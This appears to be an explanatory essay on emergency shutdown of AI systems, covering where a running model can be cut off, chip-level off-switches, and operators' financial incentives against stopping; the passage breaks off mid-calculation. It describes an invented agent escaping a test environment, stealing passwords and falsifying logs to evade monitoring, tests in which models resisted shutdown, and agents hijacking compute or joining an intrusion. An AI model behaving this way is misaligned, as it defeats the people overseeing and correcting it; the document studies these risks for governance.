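# Emergency shutdown of AI systems and the incentives to use it

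## What an emergency stop is and what using one requires

An emergency stop is an action that quickly halts or restricts a running system to prevent or limit harm. Escalators, refineries, railways and stock exchanges all have some version of one. For artificial intelligence, the popular name is "kill switch", and in July 2026 members of the US Congress from both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, 2026). Having the ability to stop a system does not guarantee that anyone will use it, even on very simple machines.

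Shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell near the bottom of a down escalator at Davis station, a subway stop just outside Boston. His clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his neck. *Escalator accident* (Braddish) describes surveillance video in which more than a dozen commuters walk past. *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (Elevator World, 2026) reports that roughly 18 minutes passed before a passer-by called the emergency number, and more than 22 before transit staff reached him. An employee finally stopped the escalator. McCluskey died ten days later.

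A marked stop button was beside the riders the whole time. The transit authority said afterwards that anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency by pressing the red button at the top or bottom. Two riders tried to help by pulling at McCluskey briefly, then moved on, according to *The Law of Stop*, an article by the law professor Oren Perez (2026) on how law deals with halting dangerous systems.

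It is unclear why they ignored the button. They may not have known about it, or may not have thought it was theirs to press. After the death the authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July 2026, it was stopped within about two minutes. The person just ahead of her had pressed the button. She had a hand injury (WHDH, 2026) and went to hospital (Axios, 2026). A month earlier, passers-by in neighbouring Cambridge had stopped an escalator that had trapped someone by loose clothing, and City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) records no injury. Publicity may well help, but these are only a few incidents, and a rider one step ahead of someone falling has more reason to react than someone passing on the stairs before dawn.

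### What counts as an emergency stop

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes kill switches as a way to quickly shut down any process "believed to be contributing" to a harmful event that is under way. The word "believed" matters because whoever stops a system usually acts on suspicion. The system must also already be running, which distinguishes an emergency stop from several measures that people group with it.

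An emergency stop is most often confused with a pause in developing new models. A pause affects how soon the next model arrives, but models already serving customers keep running, so Perez treats halting them as a separate problem. The two ideas reached the public at about the same time. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the companies building the most capable AI called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed evaluators inside the companies and coordinated checkpoints on capability. Within days, Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, suggested mandatory kill switches.

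In a rollback, the company replaces the current version with an earlier one, and the service continues. This removes only the faults that the newer version introduced. A product recall retrieves goods that customers already have, usually over weeks, and customers may keep using the goods until they return them. When an AI model runs on the company's own servers, customers have nothing to return.

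Restrictions on access are harder to classify, because some are emergency stops and others are ordinary release decisions. In June 2026 Anthropic made an ordinary release decision when it limited Claude Mythos 5, a model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers from the start. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the version it had released to the public three days before. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and the access restriction became an emergency stop in practice.

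### Immediate stops, controlled stops and the safe state

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines one category of stop as the immediate removal of power. In another category, a controlled stop, the machine comes to rest under power before the power is cut. An escalator can have both. For ordinary halts, a "glide stop" brings the steps gently to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). The emergency button acts at once, and the jolt can throw riders off their feet, but that risk is worth taking when the steps are strangling somebody.

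An abrupt stop can do far more harm in a chemical plant. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and cutting the power at the wrong moment may cause a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order until it reaches a safe state, the condition in which a system must be left so that halting it does no further damage. Even in an emergency, American workplace-safety law requires a court that halts an imminently dangerous operation to let the shutdown proceed "in a safe and orderly manner".

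An escalator is in a safe state when its steps stand still, but the safe state of an AI system can be quite hard to define. The European Union's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state, through a stop button or something similar, though as Perez points out, the requirement doesn't specify what that state is. Specifying it is hardest for agents, AI systems that take actions themselves through direct access to tools such as email, code or payment accounts. When somebody halts an agent, the tasks it has scheduled and the instructions it has sent remain in force until somebody deals with each of them. Perez imagines an agent in charge of a country's energy allocation that diverts power from the desalination plants to its own computing. Switching off the agent would not immediately restore the water supply, because the plants would need days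 to recover.

A controlled stop gives an AI system time to close open tasks and hand control to someone else, but the system keeps acting while it winds down. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a person's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. Cutting the agent off at once is probably the lesser evil there, because even a short wind-down would leave time for many more trades. The right kind of stop depends on what the system is doing at that moment, so somebody has to work out the options beforehand.

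### Four things a stop requires

Perez argues that thinking of an emergency stop as a switch leaves out most of what stopping involves. According to Perez, a working stop needs a technical means of halting the system, someone with the authority to use it, evidence that justifies acting, and a rule about whose knowledge counts.

Stopping an AI system can mean anything from revoking an agent's passwords to cutting power to a data centre. This can be almost trivial where one company controls the servers. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall. But Vermeer considers a global shutdown nearly impossible. Unlike older machines such as trains, which resist their brakes only through momentum, a capable agent may work out how its stop mechanism operates and act to defeat it. Perez concludes that the stop has to rely on controls the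 agent cannot alter.

An emergency stop requires someone with the authority to use it. Anyone present may stop an escalator. By law, a railway passenger can raise the alarm, but the driver and controllers have to check it and coordinate the stop with the trains behind. In an example from Perez, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child, who has no authority to stop it without an account. The opposite failure, in which an agent obeys someone without authority, has already happened. A stranger changed a display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to stop. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Authority to stop a system is of little use unless the system, or whoever runs it, can verify who is giving the order.

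A trigger is the evidence or measured threshold that justifies a stop. An automatic stop happens without waiting for a person to act. In a chemical plant, for example, engineers set many triggers in advance, and the protective system shuts the process down when a sensor passes the limit. A discretionary stop happens only if a person decides on it. Both kinds need a trigger, but an AI agent may drift past its assignment through a series of steps that each look sensible, and someone judging each step separately could easily miss the pattern. Dhodapkar and Pishori, whose work Perez cites, built a monitor that caught 94.7 percent of violations by agents, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred.

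**Whose knowledge counts.** At a shopping mall in Victoria, Canada, a shopper heard a noise from an escalator and pressed the emergency stop. Technical Safety BC's *Escalator noise prompts shopper to hit emergency stop button on mall escalator* (2019) traces the noise to a loose bolt, which had let a guide track drop and catch the steps. The shopper did not need to know this, because a layperson's suspicion is enough to stop an escalator. A process plant relies on certified operators. With AI, the developer, the company using the model and its customers each see different parts of the situation, and the law gives them no way to combine what they know. The dispute over the June withdrawal was largely about whose knowledge should count. The government cited a demonstrated method of getting round the models' safeguards. Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and already known, that other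 public models offered comparable capability, and that nobody had shown any harm. The two sides disputed the facts and also had no agreed rule for deciding whose assessment should prevail.

The riders at Davis station had everything on Perez's list: a working button that anyone could press, and a danger that was in plain view and took no expertise to recognise. Perez accepts that even the simplest stop depends on someone being willing to act.

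### Missed stops and false alarms

A missed stop is a failure to halt a system that somebody should have halted, as at Davis station. A false alarm is a stop that turns out to be unnecessary. Every arrangement for emergency stops has to accept some of each. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and injure riders. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. London's transport authority lets anyone press the buttons and relies on fines to deter people from doing so without reasonable cause.

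If the evidence stays the same, lowering the threshold for a stop catches more real dangers but also interrupts more harmless activity. Better monitoring can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. A gentler or narrower stop also helps, because each false alarm then does less damage and people can act on weaker signs. Feldgoise and colleagues apply this to AI when they advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will end an incident. Disconnecting one chip is much less disruptive than disconnecting a data centre.

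The two errors also look different afterwards. A company that halts its own model by mistake knows when it did so and can calculate the cost, but a missed stop is noticed only if harm follows. Worse, a stop that prevented a disaster can look exactly like a false alarm, because the disaster never happened. Anthropic's models returned in stages after the company trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. The filter served as a restart condition, a requirement that must be met before a halted system may run again. It is still debatable whether the withdrawal was necessary, and the absence of harm in the meantime does not settle the question.

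### Who can halt a commercial AI model

At least four parties can interrupt a commercial AI model. The developer can stop running the model or refuse requests to it. A company that has built the model into its own product can disconnect it or revoke an agent's access to accounts. The cloud provider, which rents out the computers, can cut off the machines or their network connection. A government can order any of these parties to act, as the Commerce Department did in June, but it generally depends on them to carry out the order. Feldgoise and colleagues note that a party other than the developer may have technical control over a given switch. Perez adds that each party can stop only part of the system. Here, "operator" means whichever party runs the system and can halt it.

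Perez's four requirements for using an emergency stop do not include an incentive to use it. Pressing the button at Davis station would have delayed the riders by a few seconds and perhaps embarrassed them, whereas a company that halts a model interrupts a service people pay for and may lose customers. Perez notes in passing that whoever profits from continued operation may lack an incentive to interrupt it. Vermeer was blunter, telling Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned" with using a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown hurts a company's operations and competitive position. The operator may also have to decide on incomplete evidence, when the losses from stopping are certain and the harm from continuing is only possible. An operator can therefore have the means, authority, evidence and expertise to stop a model and still prefer to keep it running.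 This leaves open whether an emergency stop can govern the risks of AI if the people who control it lose by using it.

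## Where a running AI system can be cut off

A commercial AI model runs on chips in a data centre, and its developer offers it over a network to customers with accounts. If the model drives an agent, other software carries out the agent's actions, and passwords and digital keys let the agent into other systems. Somebody can interrupt the system at any of these points, which Feldgoise and colleagues call "intervention levels". Each cut can be narrow or broad. On the network, for example, it might temporarily block a single address or sever the connections among many machines.

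Powerful systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The table gives rough times, counted from when somebody decides to act. Noticing the problem can take far longer. In July 2026, OpenAI needed four days to work out that its own agents were responsible for an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

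| Level | Who controls it | How fast a cut works | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | The developer | Seconds to minutes | Everyone else on the account |
| Model service | The developer | Minutes to hours | Every customer of the model |
| Tool software | The company running the agent | Seconds | Other agents on the same software |
| Credentials | The owner of each system that accepts them | Minutes, for known credentials | People and programs that share them |
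| Network connection | Cloud providers, hosting companies, internet carriers | Minutes for one machine, much longer for every route | Other users of the machine or route |
| Data centre | The building's operator, or the electricity utility | Minutes if the operator is willing, longer under a court order | Every tenant |
| Chip | Whoever issues the chip's licences, if such chips are built | Possibly days | Every job on the chip |

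### An escaped agent, level by level

Suppose a software firm is testing an agent built on a model it rents from a developer. The agent gets out of its test environment, steals a delivery company employee's password and logs in to the company's servers. There it installs a program that copies customer records to an outside address every night. It also emails a warehouse in the employee's name, ordering the release of a shipment.

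The developer's gentlest option is to suspend the software firm's account. The model then stops answering, so the agent cannot work out what to do next. The rest of the firm also loses access to the model, unless the developer can cut off only part of the account. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session or one agent, and reserves a company-wide shutdown for emergencies, Axios reports. But an agent that has stolen one password may well have stolen somebody else's access to the model too, and could carry on under that account. The nightly program would still run on schedule, because it is ordinary software that doesn't use the model.

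If the developer withdraws the model from everyone, it doesn't matter whose account the agent is using. This can happen fairly fast. Perez cites a news report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 in June. It is also the most disruptive thing a developer can do, because customers with no connection to the incident lose the service too. Withdrawal fails if copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a scenario in which a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no way to switch the agent off.

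The software around a model, called its harness, passes tasks to the model and carries out the actions the model requests, such as running code or sending mail. The software firm controls the harness in its own test environment and can stop it in seconds, while the model stays available to everyone else. For an ordinary malfunction, this is probably the best place to cut off the system. Stopping the harness is much less effective against an agent that has escaped the test environment, because the agent may have started a second harness on the delivery company's servers, where the software firm has no authority.

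Only the delivery company can cancel the stolen password, and doing so locks out the agent, the employee and any program that logs in with it. The nightly program may survive, since it is already on the server and may run with the server's own permissions. The agent may also have credentials that nobody knows about. In the scenario from Colgan and colleagues, the agent spends weeks creating new credentials until no complete list exists, and it sends its operator falsified logs so that monitoring shows nothing. MuleSoft's product also blocks an agent's credentials, and the company says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of the credentials the product manages, which don't include the stolen password.

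The delivery company can also disconnect the affected server from the network. The nightly program still runs, but it can't send the copied records out. Customers who depend on that server lose it until someone has cleaned it. Blocking only the outside address disrupts customers less, but the agent may have prepared another. If the delivery company refuses to act or can't be reached, outsiders would have to contact every carrier, exchange and hosting firm with a route to the machine, and a single missed route could defeat the effort. Colgan and colleagues judge the legal powers for doing this in the United States to be ill-suited, untested or both.

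A data centre's operator can switch off the machines inside it. This example involves at least two sites, one serving the model and one holding the delivery company's servers, and fully shutting down either also cuts off tenants who have nothing to do with the agent. Cutting the electricity from outside is even less certain to work. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on on-site backup power. Colgan and colleagues also conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully order such a cut quickly. They find the case for a power cut strongest when the system is moderately dangerous and people can find its hardware. Finding the hardware may be difficult, because running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the possible sites are smaller and more numerous. A power cut won't stop an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere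 before anyone detects it and issues an order. The nightly program may also start again when the power returns.

None of these cuts recalls the email the agent sent to the warehouse, and a clerk there will release the shipment unless somebody phones. To know about the email, responders need a reliable record of the agent's actions, kept where the agent cannot alter it. The same record would lead them to the nightly program.

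Responders would therefore need several companies, which may never have dealt with one another, to cut off the agent at about the same time. For less serious incidents, such as a customer misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an address or restricting access to the service could be enough, while an agent that has escaped unnoticed may call for a combination of broader stops. They advise officials to establish where an incident comes from, how to contact whoever controls the relevant stop, and how to verify that it worked. In this case, inactivity would be weak evidence that the agent had been stopped, because the nightly program is inactive all day anyway.

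Adding more ways to stop a system also gives attackers more targets. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026) urges caution about government mandates and warns that hackers could seize a remote shutdown mechanism or forge an order to use it. This is a good objection to one central switch that takes down a whole service, but a weaker objection to cancelling a password or ending a session, which companies need to be able to do anyway.

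### Off-switches built into chips

The cuts described so far depend on someone who controls a particular account, network or building. A switch inside the chip could work wherever the chip is, but nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded place with no internet connection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

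In this design, thousands of small circuits called security blocks sit throughout the chip. Each controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or routing data. A block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, which might be a national regulator. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature, and since every request uses a new number, nobody can reuse an old licence. A valid licence adds to the block's usage allowance. Each operation subtracts one, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so a chip that has lost power cannot work again until it gets a new licence.

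A block uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would occupy about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors. Having so many blocks makes the design hard to defeat, because an attacker would have to disable most of them, across the whole chip, without damaging nearby circuits.

Licensing is slow as an emergency stop, because a chip keeps working after the authoriser withholds the next licence until its current allowance runs out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not interrupt legitimate work. Shorter licences would halt a dangerous system sooner, but they would also turn more network faults into needless shutdowns. Withholding a licence also stops everything on the chip, because the blocks cannot distinguish one agent from another. Petrie leaves licences for particular models to future work. Someone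 who stole the signing keys could license chips without limit, and someone who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently. Petrie's remedies include keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign.

Other designs can slow a chip without stopping it completely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip whose licence has expired might keep running at reduced capacity. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for slowing a chip by degrees, on the grounds that some threats do not require a complete halt and that a halt disrupts other work on the same system.

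Most of this has not been built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It places chip off-switches in the third category, "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would need another four years to spread widely enough. If a programme began now, the chips would be widespread enough between about 2032 and 2034.

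Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed a quicker version that adds licences through firmware, the low-level software on a chip. It estimated that existing chips with common security features might support this within a year. However, somebody with physical access to the hardware could attack this version. The politics may be harder than the engineering, because a country that buys chips a foreign government can disable gives that government considerable leverage. Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative for this reason. Cloud providers can already suspend a customer's account and often do, but the customer can move to a provider in a less regulated country or run the system on its own machines.

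### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. The developer can later remove the files from its own website, but it can't stop the copies on other people's machines by suspending an account or withdrawing a service. Including a shutdown routine with the files would not help much, because anyone running a copy can delete the routine.

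Whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model can switch that copy off, and so can the cloud provider, if there is one. But no single party can stop every copy, and the Center for Data Innovation notes that the developer may not control where the model runs or whether anyone there can shut it down. The privately licensed model in the scenario from Colgan and colleagues has the same problem on a smaller scale, even though the public cannot download it. Whether a copy can be stopped depends on who controls the hardware. Chip licences could in principle be used to stop a copy regardless of who was running it, but only on new chips that contain the circuits, and smaller models can run on ordinary computers. A law that required every developer to keep a working off-switch would have to exempt open-weight models or, in effect, forbid them.

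### Systems that resist being stopped

The hypothetical agent survived being cut off in several places because of where it had left its programs and passwords. A system might also try to block a shutdown.

Some leading models have resisted shutdown in tests. Thorstad (2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*) examines the most comprehensive of these, in which Schlatter and colleagues studied thirteen models. The three most capable resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An explicit instruction to accept shutdown cut this to 2 percent or less in two of them, while the third needed much firmer wording. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that clearer instructions on how to comply eliminated resistance in three leading models. No significant harm was at stake in the original test, and newer models have overtaken the ones it covered, so it is fairly weak evidence of how a current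 agent would behave in a real emergency.

In theory, an AI system could resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable its off-switch. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents that satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the button press, even at some disadvantage to themselves.

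In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the agent values the future in which it keeps running at 10 and the future in which it shuts down at 2. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 50%, and the average outcome is worth 6. If it interferes and cuts that chance to 10%, the average rises to 9.2. In general, lowering the probability of a press from g to f gains the agent (g − f)(U − P), where U is the value of running on and P the value of shutting down. The gain is positive whenever U is larger than P. If P is larger, the agent does better by pressing the button itself. In an earlier version of *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley adds that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate the button.

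The theorem rests on six assumptions. Most are standard conditions on rational choice, for instance that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The sixth is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

Thorstad accepts the proof but argues that it describes an agent nobody has yet asked to stop. A request to shut down gives the agent new information, because people who urgently want it off may have seen a danger that it has missed. Continuing to run then looks worse to the agent, and it may prefer to shut down. A request also undermines the sixth assumption, since an agent with any regard for human wishes will not be indifferent between complying and defying. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. An argument from the theorem to a catastrophe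 would also have to show that the agent badly misunderstands what people want, or hardly cares, even when they insist. Thorstad argues that those assumptions still need to be defended, but does not claim to have refuted them.

This seems right about what the theorem proves, but it is less reassuring for an operator facing a smaller emergency. Thorstad is responding to the argument that AI might cause an existential catastrophe. An agent that would accept shutdown rather than cause such a catastrophe might still resist when the emergency involves a delivery company's customer records. A shutdown request also gives the agent information only if the agent thinks there is a good reason for it. Operators often have to stop a system on suspicion, so an agent could conclude, sometimes correctly, that the alarm was false.

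Training an agent not to resist shutdown can also make it less useful. Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad discusses, trained agents to have no preference about how long they run. In one example, an agent collects coins on a grid and can extend the game from two moves to five by pressing a button. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects both coins. The neutral agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, so it often collects fewer coins, and the loss grows with the number of coins the long game offers. Thorstad calls this a safety tax. A company whose rivals skipped this training would have a commercial reason to skip it too.

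*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores making shutdown the system's main goal and helping people its secondary goal. The developer puts the system in a weak enclosure inside a much stronger one, with an off-switch in the space between them. A system too weak to reach the switch does useful work instead, while one capable enough to be dangerous escapes the inner enclosure and shuts itself down. To guard against the system gaining unrestricted web access, for example, the designers could tell it about a website that shuts it down if it visits.

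Conitzer sketches a proof that developers who used this method would never create a dangerous system, but admits that its assumptions are strong. The designers must anticipate every dangerous capability. Progress must be gradual enough that they first try a system that can reach the switch but is not yet dangerous. That system must then press the switch, and the developers must immediately stop creating anything stronger.

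The last assumption, about people, may be the weakest of the four. Conitzer worries that developers would respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner enclosure and trying again, perhaps while competing over who will tolerate more risk. A company might even leave the mechanism out to save the small amount of effort the system would otherwise spend trying to escape.

### What the technology leaves to a decision

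The available technology determines who can stop which part of a system, how quickly, and who bears the losses. Often that technology is missing. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm, coded by two language models, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of them. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the gap was mostly technical for agents and physical harms, and mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms.

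Even with complete technical control, somebody would have to decide when the evidence is good enough and how much disruption to accept. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional machinery needed to halt AI development on demand, and treat the halt itself as a separate step that depends on political will. A single company can also have the means to stop a system but not the will. Colgan and colleagues list four reasons why earlier attempts to stop an AI system might fail, leaving cutting the power as the only option. The developer may be unable to act, the system may have turned the developer's own monitoring and credentials against it, people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control, or the developer may be unwilling to act because of commercial or legal concerns, which a better switch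 would not resolve.

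## When an operator gains by not stopping

Well before the events of 2026, researchers had noticed that companies might be reluctant to halt their own models. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) imagine a language model that has been public for a week. Between one and two in the morning, about 15 percent of requests get irrelevant answers, and over the next hour the figure climbs to about 30 percent. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users, who keep getting odd answers. By five o'clock the night security team has concluded that somebody hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the company's playbook and shuts the model down completely, without authorisation from above and without knowing the cause. The problem came from the model itself, because a user had asked one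 copy of it to develop a universal antiviral drug, and that copy had hijacked requests to the other copies to get more computing power.

The team leader weighs the risk, the scale of the problem and the unknown cause, but not what the shutdown will cost the company. Elsewhere, O'Brien and colleagues list reasons a real company might hesitate: lost profit during the outage, a damaged reputation, customers leaving for a competitor, and contracts that don't allow for a shutdown. They suggest partial remedies but leave the loss of customers to future research. The paper is an early statement of the problem, but it doesn't compare the company's losses with the harm a shutdown would prevent, which would take only simple arithmetic.

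### The decision as an inequality

Suppose an operator sees signs that its system may be about to do serious damage. Let *p* be the probability that harm follows if the system keeps running, *H* the size of that harm in money, *s* the share of it that the operator would itself pay, and *C* the operator's private cost of stopping. An operator that cares only about its own money stops when

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

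For society it doesn't matter who pays, so the share drops out and the whole expected harm counts. The cost of stopping changes too. It now includes everybody's losses, but leaves out money that merely passes from one company to another. If *K* is this social cost, society wants a stop when

*p* × *H* > *K*

Both inequalities assume that a stop would prevent the harm completely. If it would prevent only half, the left-hand sides halve.

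In an invented example, a model has a 2 percent chance of causing $20 billion in harm. The firm running it would pay a quarter of that. Halting the model for three days would cost the firm $90 million in profit and $150 million in switching loss, the future profit it loses when customers move to a rival. Users would lose $60 million because they couldn't get their work done.

| | What the firm counts | What society counts |
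|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $100 million | $400 million |
| Profit lost during the stop | $90 million | $90 million |
| Switching loss | $150 million | Nothing |
| Users' losses | Nothing | $60 million |
| Total cost of stopping | $240 million | $150 million |
| Better choice | Carry on | Stop |

The firm carries on because stopping would cost it $240 million, while its share of the harm from continuing is $100 million. Society as a whole would be better off if the firm stopped, because the total harm is $400 million and stopping would cost society $150 million. The firm would gain by stopping only if it bore more than $240 million of the harm, or 60 percent.

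Society should want a stop once the chance of harm passes 0.75 percent, but stopping is worthwhile for the firm only above 4.8 percent. Between those figures, the firm would lose money by stopping, even if it had a working switch and an accurate estimate of the danger.

The firm gains by not stopping only because of the switching loss. Without it, the firm would compare $100 million with $90 million and stop. The social cost excludes this loss because a rival earns roughly what the firm loses, apart from the expense of moving and whatever customers preferred about the old model. Some of the $90 million would probably go to rivals too, so the social cost in the table is if anything too high. But a stop prevents less harm if customers take the same dangerous work to a rival's model with the same flaw.

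### What a stop costs the operator

Lost sales are the easiest cost to estimate, but the operator may not know how long they will last. Six days after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gave July 22 as the median date for Fable 5's return, with a range running to the end of January 2027. The model returned on July 1. An operator that stops voluntarily has more control over the date than one under a government order, but it still has to find and fix the fault, and a stop that managers budget for three days could easily last three weeks. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, ideally with outside testers involved.

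FutureSearch also tried to measure how the suspension affected Anthropic's business. Its central forecast for annualised revenue in May 2027 was about $93 billion both before and after the order, largely because Anthropic's other models kept running and its fast-growing coding product relied on them. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the low end of the forecast for its market value 90 days after the sale fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. The chance of a sale by late May 2027 fell from about 88 percent to 78 percent. After the government lifted the order, FutureSearch estimated that half to three-quarters of this damage had been reversed, and Anthropic priced its shares in November.

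These are one forecaster's estimates for a stop that the government forced. FutureSearch attributes the lasting damage mainly to investors learning that the government could switch off the company's best product. After a voluntary stop, investors might instead conclude that the product is dangerous or that the company is careful, and it's hard to know which is more likely.

The suspension may also have cost less than a stop usually does, because few customers can have built much on a three-day-old model. The earlier cases that O'Brien and colleagues cite also involved new models. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, which made things up, after three days. They predict that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more customers depend on them, and that customers, shareholders and possibly regulators will press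 them not to. If so, a company's record of withdrawing new models is weak evidence of what it would do with one that hospitals and banks had used for a year.

Customers who leave may not come back. After the June order, Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might drift towards models made in their own countries. Forrester's *Total Recall* advises businesses to test fallback models before they need them and to be able to reroute work between providers. This would reduce users' losses from a stop, and so the social cost. However, a customer who has already tested a rival's model can also move to it permanently more easily, which would increase the operator's switching loss. Preparation by users could therefore make a stop more desirable for society but less attractive to the operator.

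### Why the operator would pay only part of the harm

A quarter is an invented figure, but the real share is probably low for many kinds of harm, because AI systems often harm people who have no contract with the operator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of someone using an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that isn't counted in the cost of developing the product. Perez reports that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test joined the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which had to detect and stop the attack without knowing where it came from. An outsider can sue, but can't pressure the operator by threatening to cancel a subscription.

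*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes the same imbalance in safety work generally. A developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage, while society at large benefits. The study concludes that without outside constraints, those the experts judged most responsible for reducing the risks have structural reasons not to reduce them.

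Victims who sue also have to show which system did the damage. This can be difficult when the harm is delayed or spread over many people. Even OpenAI didn't recognise its own agents at first. If victims have an even chance of proving their case and can then recover half of their losses, the operator can expect to pay a quarter of those losses. California requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents, but according to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) the law creates no new liability for the harm itself. The paper proposes reversing the burden of proof for developers that keep their methods closed, who would have to show that their model did not cause a reported harm.

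A firm can't pay more than it owns, even if a court holds it liable for all the harm it causes. If the firm in the invented example is worth $5 billion, it can pay at most a quarter of $20 billion in harm. If the possible harm is $200 billion, it can still pay only $5 billion, or 2.5 percent. The firm's expected loss stays at $100 million, while society's rises from $400 million to $4 billion. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the firm, the firm has no financial reason to care how much larger the disaster gets.

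How soon this cap matters depends on the operator. FutureSearch's central forecast valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, so $20 billion in damages would hurt the company but not use up its value. Much of that value is expected future profit, though, and some of it might vanish after the disaster that caused the damages. A small company running an agent on a rented model might reach the cap after one serious incident.

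The most extreme catastrophes would ruin everyone, including the operator. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. In its baseline, the expected loss from ruin is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a developer compares the two positions. It affects the comparison only if a developer that deploys an unsafe system would also lose its own money, set aside in advance. The model is about deployment, but an operator that expected a rival to cause the same catastrophe anyway could reason the same way about stopping.

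Making the operator liable doesn't always change its behaviour. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a model provider that becomes liable for accidents at the firms using its model passes the expense on to them in higher fees, and neither safety investment nor anyone's profit changes. That seems less of a problem in an emergency, because the provider has already set its fees and stopping still reduces the damages it has to pay. Liability might therefore do more to encourage stopping than to encourage earlier investment in safety.

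The operator's share also includes what it would lose outside court, such as customers and investors' confidence. After a small but embarrassing failure, these losses may exceed the victims' total losses, which might help explain why Microsoft shut down Tay so quickly.

### Waiting for more evidence

An operator that would rather not stop can always say that it needs more evidence, and often this is true. Waiting is sensible if the evidence could change the decision and will probably arrive before the harm.

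Suppose that in the invented example engineers can find out for certain within six hours whether the danger is real, and that the alternative is to stop at once for the full three days. Let *r* be the chance that a real danger strikes before they finish. For society, stopping at once costs $150 million, and the expected cost of waiting is

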